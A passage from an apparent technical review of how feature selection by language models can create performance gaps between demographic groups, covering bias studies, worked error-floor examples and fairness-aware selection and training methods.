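When the researchers then removed sex from the records, the gap fell to 27 points. On COMPAS, where they compared African American defendants with all others, removing race reduced the gap from 33 points to 16. Roughly half of the disparity therefore came through the remaining columns, because nothing else in the prompt distinguished the groups. In the census data, those columns included occupation, marital status and a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife".

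This result fits the idea that a model overrates features tied to a stereotyped group, but it does not prove it. Men and women in the census data differ in ways that affect pay, such as working hours, so even a model that weighed every feature correctly could have a gap between them. GPT-3.5 may also have memorised these public datasets. However, a model that had only learned the patterns in the census data should have had a gap closer to the neural network's 12 points.

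Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap. Putting 50 solved examples in the prompt helped, but disparities on the census data and COMPAS stayed larger than those of conventional models. When they reversed the answers in the examples, the gap in the census data fell to just 4 points, but the predictions became much worse. Retraining GPT-3.5 on the full census data, through a service OpenAI offered, reduced the gap to 7 points, below that of the neural network. The associations from the training text could therefore be overridden, but doing so required data on real people's outcomes.

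The third dataset, on German credit, shows that a small gap can be misleading. GPT-3.5 classified almost everyone as a good risk, so the difference between men and women was close to zero, but its accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that vague feature names may have been the cause.

The study tested only GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and used one style of prompt. Its broad finding has partly held up. GPT-4o and Gemini still gave weight to sex in the functions Chen and colleagues tested, but newer models do not always favour the same groups, as the résumé experiment below shows.

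### Race and its proxies inside a model

Researchers can look for the associations directly in open-weight models. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. One of their two datasets contained sentences from hospital notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning the need for a Spanish interpreter.

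The researchers first trained a simple classifier to read the patient's race from the model's internal state, which gave them a direction in that state for each group. Next, they searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in one of these directions, and checked which words those neurons made more likely. Finally, they reversed and amplified the output of these neurons while the model guessed patients' race from the hints alone.

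The neurons linked to explicit labels favoured words such as "Asian" and "African", while those linked to hints favoured places such as Haiti, Vietnam and Moscow. The two sets overlapped only partly. Some neurons also had hostile or painful associations. In Qwen2.5, one neuron linked to Black patients favoured "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". In all three models, neurons linked to Native Americans favoured words about colonial rule.

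A feature called "needs interpreter" may activate associations with particular countries and groups even though the prompt never mentions race. A model could follow an instruction to ignore race and still let it affect a score through this proxy.

The interventions showed that such associations are hard to remove. Llama 3.1 had wrongly labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Altering the neurons for explicit labels corrected around 80% of its errors, while altering those for hints worked less well and left some of the original bias. Even the better result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had only three groups to choose from, so suppressing "Asian" made "White" a likely answer whether or not the model had become fairer. The figures for the other two models are based on fewer than 40 errors each.

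Hu and colleagues tested guesses about race, not choices of features. They found that proxies activate racial associations, but the claim that this raises or lowers a feature's importance score is still an inference. Users of a closed model cannot run such a test.

### People about whom little is written

There is reason to expect underrating because a language model's score for a feature depends on how often and how clearly its training text links that feature to the outcome. If people rarely write about informal savings clubs in connection with loans, the model is unlikely to score them highly, however well they predict repayment among the people who use them. Jeong and colleagues warn that language models may select features poorly in rare or highly specialised fields. Their warning is about subject areas rather than social groups, but the cause would be the same.

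LLM-Score adds to the problem by giving each feature a single score for all borrowers. Suppose the savings-club record would improve accuracy by 10 percentage points for a tenth of the applicants and do nothing for the rest. It would add one point to overall accuracy, so a feature that added two points for everyone would rightly rank higher. Even a model with perfect knowledge and no prejudice could therefore leave out the feature that one group most needs.

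Statistical methods have the same weakness when they use the whole dataset at once, but repeating the calculation within each group would reveal the 10 points. An analyst with only a language model can ask it for separate scores for each group, but its answers would draw on the same limited text about the smaller group.

### When later training changes the direction

After a model learns from text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This later training can also change how the model treats groups, so a stereotype in the original text does not determine which groups the finished model will favor.

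Prasanna Tambe and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral job applications that differed only in names and pronouns, which signalled race and sex. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, the models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The difference persisted when the researchers changed the prompt or removed the interview transcripts. The magazine suggests that developers may have overcorrected for the original bias, but the experiment compared finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

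A model may also treat groups the same when it should not. Difference awareness is the ability to recognise when a difference between groups should affect the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on four sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions in each set called for equal treatment and half for different treatment. One question asked whether colleges should try to increase the number of Black teachers, the number of White teachers, or neither. The benchmark counts "Black teachers" as correct because they are underrepresented, but a model that defaults to equal treatment answers "neither".

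Earlier studies had concluded that models lack this ability. Zhang and colleagues argue that models often have it but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They identified neurons associated with each principle in seven open-weight models. When they asked the questions in the ordinary way, the equal-treatment neurons were more active in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models.

They then had the models answer each question in two steps, first deciding whether the groups should be treated differently and then giving an answer. This method was the best of five at recognising cases that called for different treatment in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. But the first step was unreliable. GPT-5.6 Luna decided in favour of different treatment in 11% to 97% of cases, depending on the question set, when the correct share was always 50%. On two of the four sets, giving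 the models the correct first decision barely improved their final answers.

These questions concern what is fair, and many of the benchmark's answers are open to dispute. Medicine has clearer cases, because age and sex affect the risk of many diseases, including breast cancer. A language model too strongly inclined toward equal treatment might leave them out and make the downstream model worse for everyone. No experiment described here tests this on medical features, but the results on generated code make it plausible. Once Chen and colleagues named an attribute as protected, GPT-4o stopped giving it any noticeable influence, whatever the task. If a hospital copied such an instruction from a bank, age could be left out of its heart failure model.

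## How the chosen features produce performance gaps between groups

Any choice of features limits how accurate the downstream model can be, and the limit can be much stricter for one group than for another. For example, if a hospital leaves age out of its heart failure model, then however carefully the model is trained, two patients with the same recorded values will get the same prediction, even if one is 40 and the other 80.

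### The error floor

For a group g and a set of features S, the limit is the lowest error rate that any rule could reach in that group:

ε(g, S) = min over all rules f of P(f(Xₛ) ≠ Y | A = g)

Xₛ stands for a person's values on the features in S. The best possible rule predicts the outcome that is more common among group members with the same values. Suppose 70 of every 100 foreign-born applicants with identical files repay their loans. The best rule predicts that all 100 will repay and is wrong about 30, however many past loans the bank has on record.

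Adding a feature can lower this floor or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If T contains all the features in S and some others, then

ε(g, T) ≤ ε(g, S)

because any rule that uses S is also a rule that uses T and ignores the extra columns. A real model may still overfit when it gets more columns. That error comes on top of the floor:

error(g) = ε(g, S) + excess(g), with excess(g) ≥ 0

The difference in error between groups b and a is therefore

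(ε(b, S) − ε(a, S)) + (excess(b) − excess(a))

More data or a better algorithm can shrink only the excess error, because the selector determines the floor. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) makes the same split. It calls the floor "noise" and divides the excess into bias, which is systematic departure from the best rule, and variance, which comes from chance in the training sample. The paper proves that when two groups have different floors, a model can have equal error in both only if it gets additional information or departs from the best rule. Changing the cutoff for one group, or giving its rows more weight in training, only produces a different rule f for the same features, so neither can take a group below its floor.

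### Two features and two groups

Suppose 80% of the bank's applicants were born in the country (group A) and 20% were born abroad (group B). Half of each group would repay. The bank knows whether each applicant has a clean record with other lenders (X₁) and whether they pay regularly into a savings club (X₂). A feature matches the outcome if it is "yes" for someone who repays or "no" for someone who does not. X₁ matches for 90% of group A but only 60% of group B, where many people have little credit history. X₂ matches for 60% of group A and 90% of group B. The two features are independent given the outcome and the group.

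If the list has room for only one feature, the overall accuracy is

X₁: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%

X₂: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%

A selector that optimizes for overall accuracy picks X₁. The lowest possible error with X₁ is 10% in group A and 40% in group B, so the most accurate model has a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups.

With X₁ alone, the bank can close this gap only by making its decisions about group A worse. Suppose it follows X₁ for the same share w of applicants in each group and tosses a coin for the rest. Its accuracy, in percent, is 50 + 40w in group A and 50 + 10w in group B. These are equal only when w is 0 and every decision is a coin toss. If the bank knows each applicant's group, it can follow X₁ for everyone in group B and toss a coin for three-quarters of group A. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 60% in group A and stays at 60% in group B.

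Adding X₂ lowers group B's floor to 10%, but the model can reach that floor without harming group A only if it has each applicant's group label. X₁ and X₂ disagree on 4,200 of 10,000 applicants, and X₁ is correct for 3,000 of those because most applicants are in group A. Without a group label, the most accurate rule therefore still follows X₁ every time, and the gap stays at 30 points.

The bank could instead follow X₁ in a share w of the disagreements and X₂ in the rest. Its accuracy is then 60 + 30w in group A and 90 − 30w in group B, so both groups get 75% when w is one half. No rule without the group label can do better for both groups, because each disagreement helps one group only at the other's expense, and the two accuracies never add up to more than 150%. Equal accuracy now benefits group B, which gains 300 correct decisions compared with always following X₁, but group A loses 1,200.

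When the model has both features and the group label, it can predict from X₁ in group A and from X₂ in group B, and it is correct for about 90% of each group.

| Information and rule | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, most accurate rule | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| X₁, equal accuracy without the label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| X₁ and the label, best equal accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| X₁ and X₂, most accurate rule | 90% | 60% | 84% |
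| X₁ and X₂, best equal accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| X₁, X₂ and the label | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Once X₁ is on the list, adding either X₂ or the label alone does not improve overall accuracy, but adding both raises it by six points. An analyst who adds one column at a time and keeps it only if overall accuracy rises would therefore stop at X₁.

A statistical method and a language model could both choose X₁ here, but for different reasons. If 80% of the applicants came from group B instead, X₂ would be the more accurate feature, and a statistical method using the bank's records would switch to it. A language model that sees only the feature names, and whose training text covers credit records more than savings clubs, would probably still choose X₁. The bank's model would then be right about only 66% of applicants.

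*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* studied predictors of bowel growths that are cancerous or likely to become so. The researchers ran one selection algorithm on European American patients, on African American patients and on everyone together. The European American and African American lists of selected predictors shared only age and years of smoking. Body mass index and family history were only on the European American list, and diabetes was only on the African American list. The list for everyone was the European American one with one more predictor. The algorithm did not select race for the combined model, so the researchers added it by hand. All three models explained little of the variation in who had the disease, so some of the differences between the lists may be due to chance.

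### The dispute over unawareness

The rule that reaches 90% in both groups treats people with identical files differently, which lawyers call disparate treatment. An applicant with a clean credit record and no savings club gets a loan if born in the country but is refused if born abroad. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by characteristics including national origin, race and sex, so an American bank probably could not use the rule. Bui and colleagues, who defend fairness through unawareness, argue that higher accuracy alone does not justify using a sensitive attribute as a predictor in high-risk decisions.

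Unawareness also offers some protection when the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed every case in the first group and only half the cases in the second. A model given the group label will learn from these records that the second group has half the risk, and will score its members lower than patients in the first group with the same symptoms. These scores will look accurate when checked against the same records. Without the group label, the model gives patients with the same symptoms the same score, unless other features reveal their group. Removing the attribute can also narrow a gap in practice, as it did when Liu and colleagues removed sex from the records they gave GPT-3.5.

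Bui and colleagues also say that failures such as COMPAS taught researchers to exclude sensitive attributes. But COMPAS did not ask defendants about their race, so it is better evidence that excluding such attributes does little to guarantee fairness.

The best evidence for keeping demographic variables in prediction models comes from medicine, where there is a growing trend to remove them, according to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025). *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* tested what happens when race and ethnicity are removed from a model that doctors use to decide how often to screen women. With race and ethnicity included, the model predicted as many advanced cancers among Black women as occurred. Without them, it predicted only 61 for every 100 that occurred. The share of Black women's advanced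 cancers that were in women rated intermediate or high risk dropped from 75.3% to 47.5%, so many of these women could have missed extra screening. The model without race and ethnicity also overestimated Asian women's risk by 28%.

A study of 4,230 patients with colorectal cancer supports the same conclusion. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) found that including race and ethnicity improved both predictions for minority patients and several measures of fairness.

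One reason may be that the same feature can mean different things in different groups, as X₁ does in the bank example. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares a race-blind model of colorectal cancer risk with one that lets family history count differently for Black and White participants, and argues that such an adjustment can compensate for differences in data quality. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) found the same problem in census survey data on income and public health insurance. When the outcome depended on race or ethnicity beyond what the other features captured, models that left out race or ethnicity were miscalibrated, meaning their predicted risks did not match the actual rates in each group. Models that included it were calibrated in every case.

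A model may still use the attribute when it is withheld. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) discusses models that must satisfy statistical parity without taking the attribute as an input. Earlier work had proved that such classifiers implicitly estimate the attribute from other features. They may then discriminate within a group, for example by treating foreign-born applicants differently if their files resemble those of native-born applicants.

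Much of the disagreement about whether to drop the group attribute depends on which part of the data is unreliable. If the outcomes are accurate but the features are less informative about one group, dropping the attribute can widen a gap between groups. Keeping it can entrench a gap if the outcomes reflect discrimination. That is a greater concern with arrest records than with cancer diagnoses, though diagnoses also miss people who were never tested. Neither argument settles whether using the attribute is legal, because a law against disparate treatment may apply even where using it would help the disadvantaged group.

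An institution can also use the sensitive attribute to choose features and check results while keeping it out of the downstream model. According to Bui and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act encourages organisations to collect sensitive data for such purposes. In the bank example, measuring accuracy within each group would show how useful X₂ is for group B. The bank could then add X₂ and get 75% accuracy in both groups without giving the model the group label, but it could not reach 90%.

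### Measured effects of feature selection

Zawad and Washington (2024), in *Evaluating Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used gender in this way on three public medical datasets. They ranked the features separately for men and women with six methods and averaged the rankings, so that both genders counted equally whatever their share of the patients. They then added features in that order and chose the length of list with the highest value of

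½ × balanced accuracy + ½ × (1 − |1 − DI|)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Disparate impact (DI) is one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's. For comparison, the researchers selected the same number of features by correlation and trained the same type of model on them.

| Prediction | Records | Equalized-odds gap: correlation | Equalized-odds gap: fair selection | Balanced accuracy: correlation | Balanced accuracy: fair selection |
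|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, from typing | 83 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Grade of glioma, a brain tumour | 839 | 0.104 | 0.022 | 75.8% | 87.5% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6,611 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 69.6% | 71.0% |

The coronary data are the best evidence, because they have the most records and both measures improved. On the Parkinson's data, the gap changed by far less than it varies between repeated samples. The 12-point rise in accuracy on the glioma data suggests that correlation was a weak baseline. The fair method also combined six rankings and used a fairness measure to set the length of the list, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from counting men and women equally.

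Ordinary selection methods can also affect gaps. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard filters on six datasets and also tried dropping the sensitive attribute. The table shows the change in the gap between groups' true positive rates, in percentage points. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Dropping the attribute | Keeping the top k features | Keeping the top 10% | Keeping features that pass a statistical test |
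|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income: sex | −9 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| COMPAS: race | −5 | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| Bank marketing: age | −3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Law school: sex | −3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Student grades: sex | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart disease: sex | +5 | +4 | +4 | 0 |

Dropping the sensitive attribute narrowed the gap on five of the six datasets, while the filters widened it more often than they narrowed it. The filter result agrees with earlier studies that Monjezi and colleagues cite, in which models trained on fewer features were often less fair. It would also make sense if shorter feature lists raise the lowest achievable error more for some groups than for others. But most of the changes are small, and the heart disease dataset has only 297 patients.

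The researchers then tested whether such effects persisted after small changes in the data. For each dataset they inferred a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The data often did not determine the direction of an arrow, for example whether gender influences occupation or the reverse. The researchers generated artificial datasets from the possible graphs, discarded records that did not resemble the original data, and searched for pairs of datasets on which the same practice had opposite effects.

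The paper reports that dropping sex narrowed the gap by 13 points on one artificial version of the census data and widened it by 9 points on another. Its results table instead shows changes of up to 6 points in either direction for two types of model and only reductions for the third, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The search also looked for extreme cases, so it can show that a reversal is possible but not how common reversals are. Even so, a feature list that was fair in one hospital may not be fair in another.

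### When the language model makes the prediction

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) shows what can happen when a language model gives special weight to one historically predictive feature. The model did not select the features, but used records of 471 people whom a nonprofit had contacted on the streets to predict the best housing each would reach by 2021. The outcomes were on a four-level scale from staying on the streets to permanent supportive housing.

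In a conventional model trained on the same records, the most predictive feature was the best housing a person had reached before 2019. Lee and colleagues highlighted this feature in their prompts to two Llama models. Some prompts also included summaries of outreach workers' notes. To measure fairness, they compared the true positive rate of each racial or gender group with the overall rate, separately for each level of housing. The table gives the average and largest differences before and after they highlighted past housing.

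| Model | Accuracy | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no further training | 33.1% → 61.5% | 0.028 → 0.042 | 0.088 → 0.141 |
| Smaller model, with summaries | 47.0% → 59.7% | 0.044 → 0.032 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
| Larger model, trained on the task | 70.2% → 69.7% | 0.071 → 0.042 | 0.209 → 0.157 |
| Larger model, trained, with summaries | 68.6% → 68.6% | 0.021 → 0.060 | 0.097 → 0.470 |

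Highlighting the feature greatly improved the accuracy of the smaller model but not of the larger one, which had already learned from real outcomes. The largest difference between groups grew in three of the four setups, and the average difference grew in two. Lee and colleagues suggest that past housing reflects unequal access by race and gender, so emphasising it reinforces the old pattern. This is plausible but does not explain why both differences shrank for the larger model without summaries.

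The jump to 0.470 may involve very few people. The researchers set aside 15% of the records for testing, about 71 people, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. The test set would then include about 14 women spread over four levels of housing, with only a handful in each. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that standard fairness measures often show violations in small groups that are essentially noise, and recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

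### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure performance gaps between groups after a language model has selected the features and compare them with the gaps after another selector. *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (2024), a survey, repeats the concern that biased selection could lead to such gaps, but only as a possibility. Memar and colleagues recently compared selectors on predictive performance and the number of features kept.

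The closest result is from *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (Aldeia, Herman and La Cava, 2025), in which GPT-4o wrote a short program to identify, from health records, patients whose high blood pressure persists despite several drugs. GPT-4o revised the program up to ten times using feedback on its mistakes. The final version used seven features, including average blood pressure and potassium prescriptions. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on 300 new patients, but it performed worse for Black women and white women than for other groups.

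The program did not use race or sex because neither was on the list of features that experts had narrowed down for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also chose the cutoffs and weights, which the researchers later adjusted with an optimiser, so the worse performance for women may have nothing to do with the choice of features. The researchers compared groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher where a condition is more common. In this study, 26% of Black patients and 11% of white patients had the condition, so comparisons between these groups are harder to interpret.

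In a second study, *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two language-model agents to build, from start to finish, classifiers that detect skin cancer in photographs. The agents' classifiers were less accurate than experts' classifiers and had larger AUROC gaps between skin tones. The experts used the same training photographs, so the error floor cannot explain the whole gap, and the agents' design and training choices must have added to it. But the classifiers worked from images, so the study provides little evidence about choosing columns in a table.

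A direct test would change only the selector, keep the dataset, downstream model and number of features the same, and compare AUROC within each group. It should include random selection and a statistical method such as LASSO, because any short list of features can produce a gap. Much of the material for this test already exists. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 select features for predicting income and public health insurance from the American Community Survey, and *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* divided data for the same two tasks by race and ethnicity.

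## Fairness methods that use data, and what they need that a prompt does not give

An analyst who has data on people's outcomes can select features separately for each group or build fairness into the training objective. Jeong and colleagues cited three papers on changing the objective, which cover fair representations, worst-group training and retraining a network's last layer. All three take the input columns as given and change what a model does with them. A bank could therefore use these methods after a language model had chosen its columns, but none could reduce a group's error below the minimum that those columns allow.

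### Separate selection for each group

The simplest remedy is to split the rows by group and run an ordinary method, such as the LASSO, on each part. In the earlier example with two features, this would choose the credit record for applicants born in the country and the savings club for those born abroad. But small groups have few rows, so with 200 columns and 100 foreign-born borrowers, many columns will correlate with the outcome by chance. Pooling all the rows reduces that risk but applies the same weights to everyone.

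Dondelinger and Mukherjee (2016), in *High-dimensional regression over disease subgroups*, proposed a compromise. Their method minimises

Σₖ { ‖yₖ − Xₖβₖ‖² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼₖ| + γ Σₖ′﹥ₖ τₖₖ′ ‖βₖ − βₖ′‖² }

For group k, yₖ holds the outcomes, Xₖ the features and βₖ the weights. The first term is the squared error. The second is the LASSO penalty, which sets some weights to zero, so each group can have its own list of features. The third penalises differences between the groups' weights. When γ is zero, the groups share no information, and as γ grows, their models approach a single model. The analyst can also set τ higher for pairs of groups that resemble each other. On data about Alzheimer's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cancer cells, the method sometimes predicted better than either fitting one model to all groups or fitting each group separately, and it stayed competitive where one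 of those approaches already worked well. The groups were clinical categories and tissue types, so the study did not test social groups.

Separate lists usually lead to separate downstream models. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, train several models for each group that approve different numbers of people. They then pick one model per group so that the combination has the lowest joint loss. One such loss is

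(ρ/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − zᵢ| + ((1 − ρ)/n) Σₖ |Pₖ − P/K|

Here n is the number of people, zᵢ is the decision about person i, Pₖ is the number of approvals in group k, P is the total number of approvals and K is the number of groups. The weight ρ ranges from 0, where only equal numbers of approvals across groups count, to 1, where only errors count. Whoever sets ρ has to state how much accuracy to give up for equality.

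Dwork and colleagues tested decoupling on 47 public datasets. They had no sensitive attributes for these, so they used each dataset's first yes-or-no column instead. Decoupling improved performance on many datasets and reduced it much less often. However, the method requires the group of every new applicant, and the researchers warn that some jurisdictions prohibit using different models for different groups in tasks such as hiring.

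A separate model can also be worse for a small group than the pooled model. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) therefore compares the two for each group and keeps the better one, so no group loses accuracy, at least on the data used for the comparison.

### Fairness as a constraint

Other methods keep one list for everyone but restrict which lists are acceptable. In simplified notation, *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (2024) looks for the set of features S that minimises

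P(C(S) ≠ Y) + λ|S|, subject to gap(S) ≤ ε

C(S) is the prediction of a classifier trained on S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The gap between two groups is the larger of their difference in true positive rate and their difference in false positive rate, and ε is the largest gap the analyst will accept.

Checking a list against this constraint directly means training a model on it and measuring the model's errors in each group. There are usually too many possible lists to try them all, so the analyst needs a way to choose which ones to try. In *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022) start with a set of candidate lists, then repeatedly combine and randomly alter the better ones. They score each list on its departure from statistical parity and on F1, which is high when a model finds most of the positive cases and raises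 few false alarms. The search drops any list that another list beats on both scores, and a person chooses among the rest.

The constraint can also apply to the training of the downstream model, with the columns fixed. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, attach a price λₖ to each fairness constraint and look for a balance point of

error(h) + Σₖ λₖ × violationₖ(h)

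where h is the classifier. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Convert the current prices into a cost for each possible decision about each person in the data.
2. Train a classifier that minimises the total cost.
3. Raise the prices of the constraints that the classifiers so far violate, and lower the others.

Training stops when neither new penalty weights nor a new classifier would change the result by more than a small amount. For each prediction, the final model uses one of the trained classifiers, chosen at random.

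Suppose that 20% of a bank's applicants were born abroad and that the bank approves them less often than applicants overall. A price of 0.05 on this shortfall adds

0.05 × (overall approval rate − foreign-born approval rate)

to the objective. Approving a native-born applicant raises only the overall rate, so it costs an extra 0.05. Approving a foreign-born applicant raises both rates, and its net effect is 0.05 − 0.05/0.2 = −0.20. If a mistake normally costs 1, refusing a good payer born abroad now costs 1.20, and approving a defaulter born abroad costs 0.80. For native-born applicants the two costs are 0.95 and 1.05.

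The fairness requirement reaches the learning algorithm only through these costs, so the algorithm needs neither a definition of fairness nor anyone's group label. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a black box that accepts new costs and trains again. The bank needs group labels for its past borrowers but not for new applicants.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model for whichever group it serves worst. The method, known as group DRO, looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

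min over θ of max over g of (average loss in group g)

One fairness method gives more weight to groups with a high loss during training and uses gradients to adjust the model. It requires the features, outcome and group of every training example, but not the group of new cases.

Minimising the worst group's error is a different goal from equal accuracy. In the two-feature example, with only the credit record and no group label, equal accuracy meant 50% for both groups. Worst-group training would leave their accuracies at 90% and 60%, because lowering accuracy for the better-served group does not help the other. If the model also had the savings-club column, worst-group training would reach 75% in both groups, so it depends on the available columns as much as equal accuracy does.

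The experiments used photographs and text. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Its four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and the groups are defined by hair colour and gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict how two sentences are related, and negation words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

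| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO worked well only when the researchers stopped training early or penalised large weights. A large neural network can fit every training example, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group, leaving the new objective nothing to correct. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was at most three points below that of ordinary training. A small model with twenty columns usually cannot fit every borrower, so a bank might have less trouble, but these experiments did not use tabular data.

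### Changing what the model sees or how it weighs it

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's row with a new description that should hide the person's group. The description is a set of probabilities, one for each of K prototypes, which are artificial profiles that the method learns. A person has a high probability for the profiles that their own row resembles. The method minimises

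L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z sums the difference between the two groups' average probabilities over all prototypes. L_x measures how much of the original row is lost, and L_y measures errors in predicting the outcome. The analyst sets the three A weights to balance the three terms.

Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities. So if L_z is zero, both groups have the same average prediction. The bank could still approve the groups at different rates, because groups with the same average can have different shares of people above the bank's cutoff.

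The full method also learns a separate weight for each feature in each group. In Zemel and colleagues' example, economics grades predict success at university in one community and sport predicts it in another. A weight near zero almost removes a feature, so the method can come close to selecting different features for each group. Because the weights depend on the group, the method needs each new applicant's group.

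Last-layer retraining changes only the last layer of a trained neural network. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the last layer turns the embedding into a prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps the embeddings and trains a new last layer on a small dataset where the misleading pattern does not hold. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used data that the network had not been trained on. They trained a new last layer on each of ten random samples with equal numbers of examples from each group, then averaged the weights.

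On Waterbirds, this raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of a network trained with group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. The ordinary network had therefore already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Reweighting could help the network because its embedding still contained the information that its last layer underused. But if the selector leaves the savings-club record out of its short list of columns, the downstream model cannot reweight it.

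### What the methods need

| Method | Rows with known outcomes | Group labels | What the analyst changes | Access to the model in training | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate selection | Yes | In training, and in use if each group has its own model | The rows used | None beyond running the method | One per group |
| Search for fair lists | Yes | In training | The score or limit for a list | Predictions | One per candidate list |
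| Reductions | Yes | In training | The cost of each decision | Ability to retrain with new costs | Several |
| Group DRO | Yes | In training | The loss | Gradients | One training run |
| Fair representations | Yes | In training, and in use with separate feature weights | The loss | Gradients | One training run |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | For the balanced data | The mix of rows | Embeddings | Last layer only |

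Every method in the table needs rows with known outcomes and group labels. Only the last three also need gradients or embeddings, which come from the model that makes the predictions. A bank that trains its own downstream model can get these even if the language model that selects the features is closed.

An LLM-Score prompt names one feature and one outcome, and contains almost nothing from this table. It has no rows of data for comparing groups, no loss to change and no setting like ε or ρ. The analyst could add "give fairness a weight of 0.3" to the prompt, and the scores might change, but no calculation would connect the 0.3 to an approval rate or an error rate.

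### Asking for scores for one group

An analyst might try to imitate separate selection by asking how important savings are for predicting repayment among foreign-born applicants. The two procedures look alike but take different inputs:

Separate selection: list for group a = select(Xₐ, yₐ)

Language model: score of feature j for group a = M(prompt(cⱼ, c_y, name of a))

Xₐ and yₐ are the group's records, whereas the prompt contains only the group's name. Suppose two banks have foreign-born applicants. At one bank, many of these applicants belong to savings clubs, and membership predicts repayment well. At the other, membership does not predict repayment. Separate selection would give the banks different feature lists, but the language model would give them the same scores, apart from random variation between replies, because their prompts would be identical.

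The scores would reflect what people have written about foreign-born borrowers, including stereotypes. Naming the group could also change the scores for reasons unrelated to lending. For example, attributes stopped having any noticeable influence on GPT-4o once Chen and colleagues named them as protected. No published study appears to have compared such group-specific scores with how important the features are in each group's data.

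The analyst can put data into the prompt, for example by adding the correlation between savings and repayment within each group. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) describes prediction methods that turn table rows into sentences and show the model a few labelled examples. Earlier studies that it cites reported that well-chosen examples improved both accuracy and fairness. In LLM-Seq, the analyst already reports the downstream model's performance after each choice, and could report the AUROC of the worst-served group instead of the average. The language model would then propose lists for a search like that of Rehman and colleagues, even though its weights stayed closed. This would be simple to test, but it requires the labelled rows that name-based selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

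### Closed weights and missing data

The difficulty of building group fairness into selection by a language model has two sources, closed weights and missing data.

| | No data on applicants | Data with outcomes and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Select by name, with no way to measure a gap | Measure gaps, search for fairer lists, constrain the downstream model |
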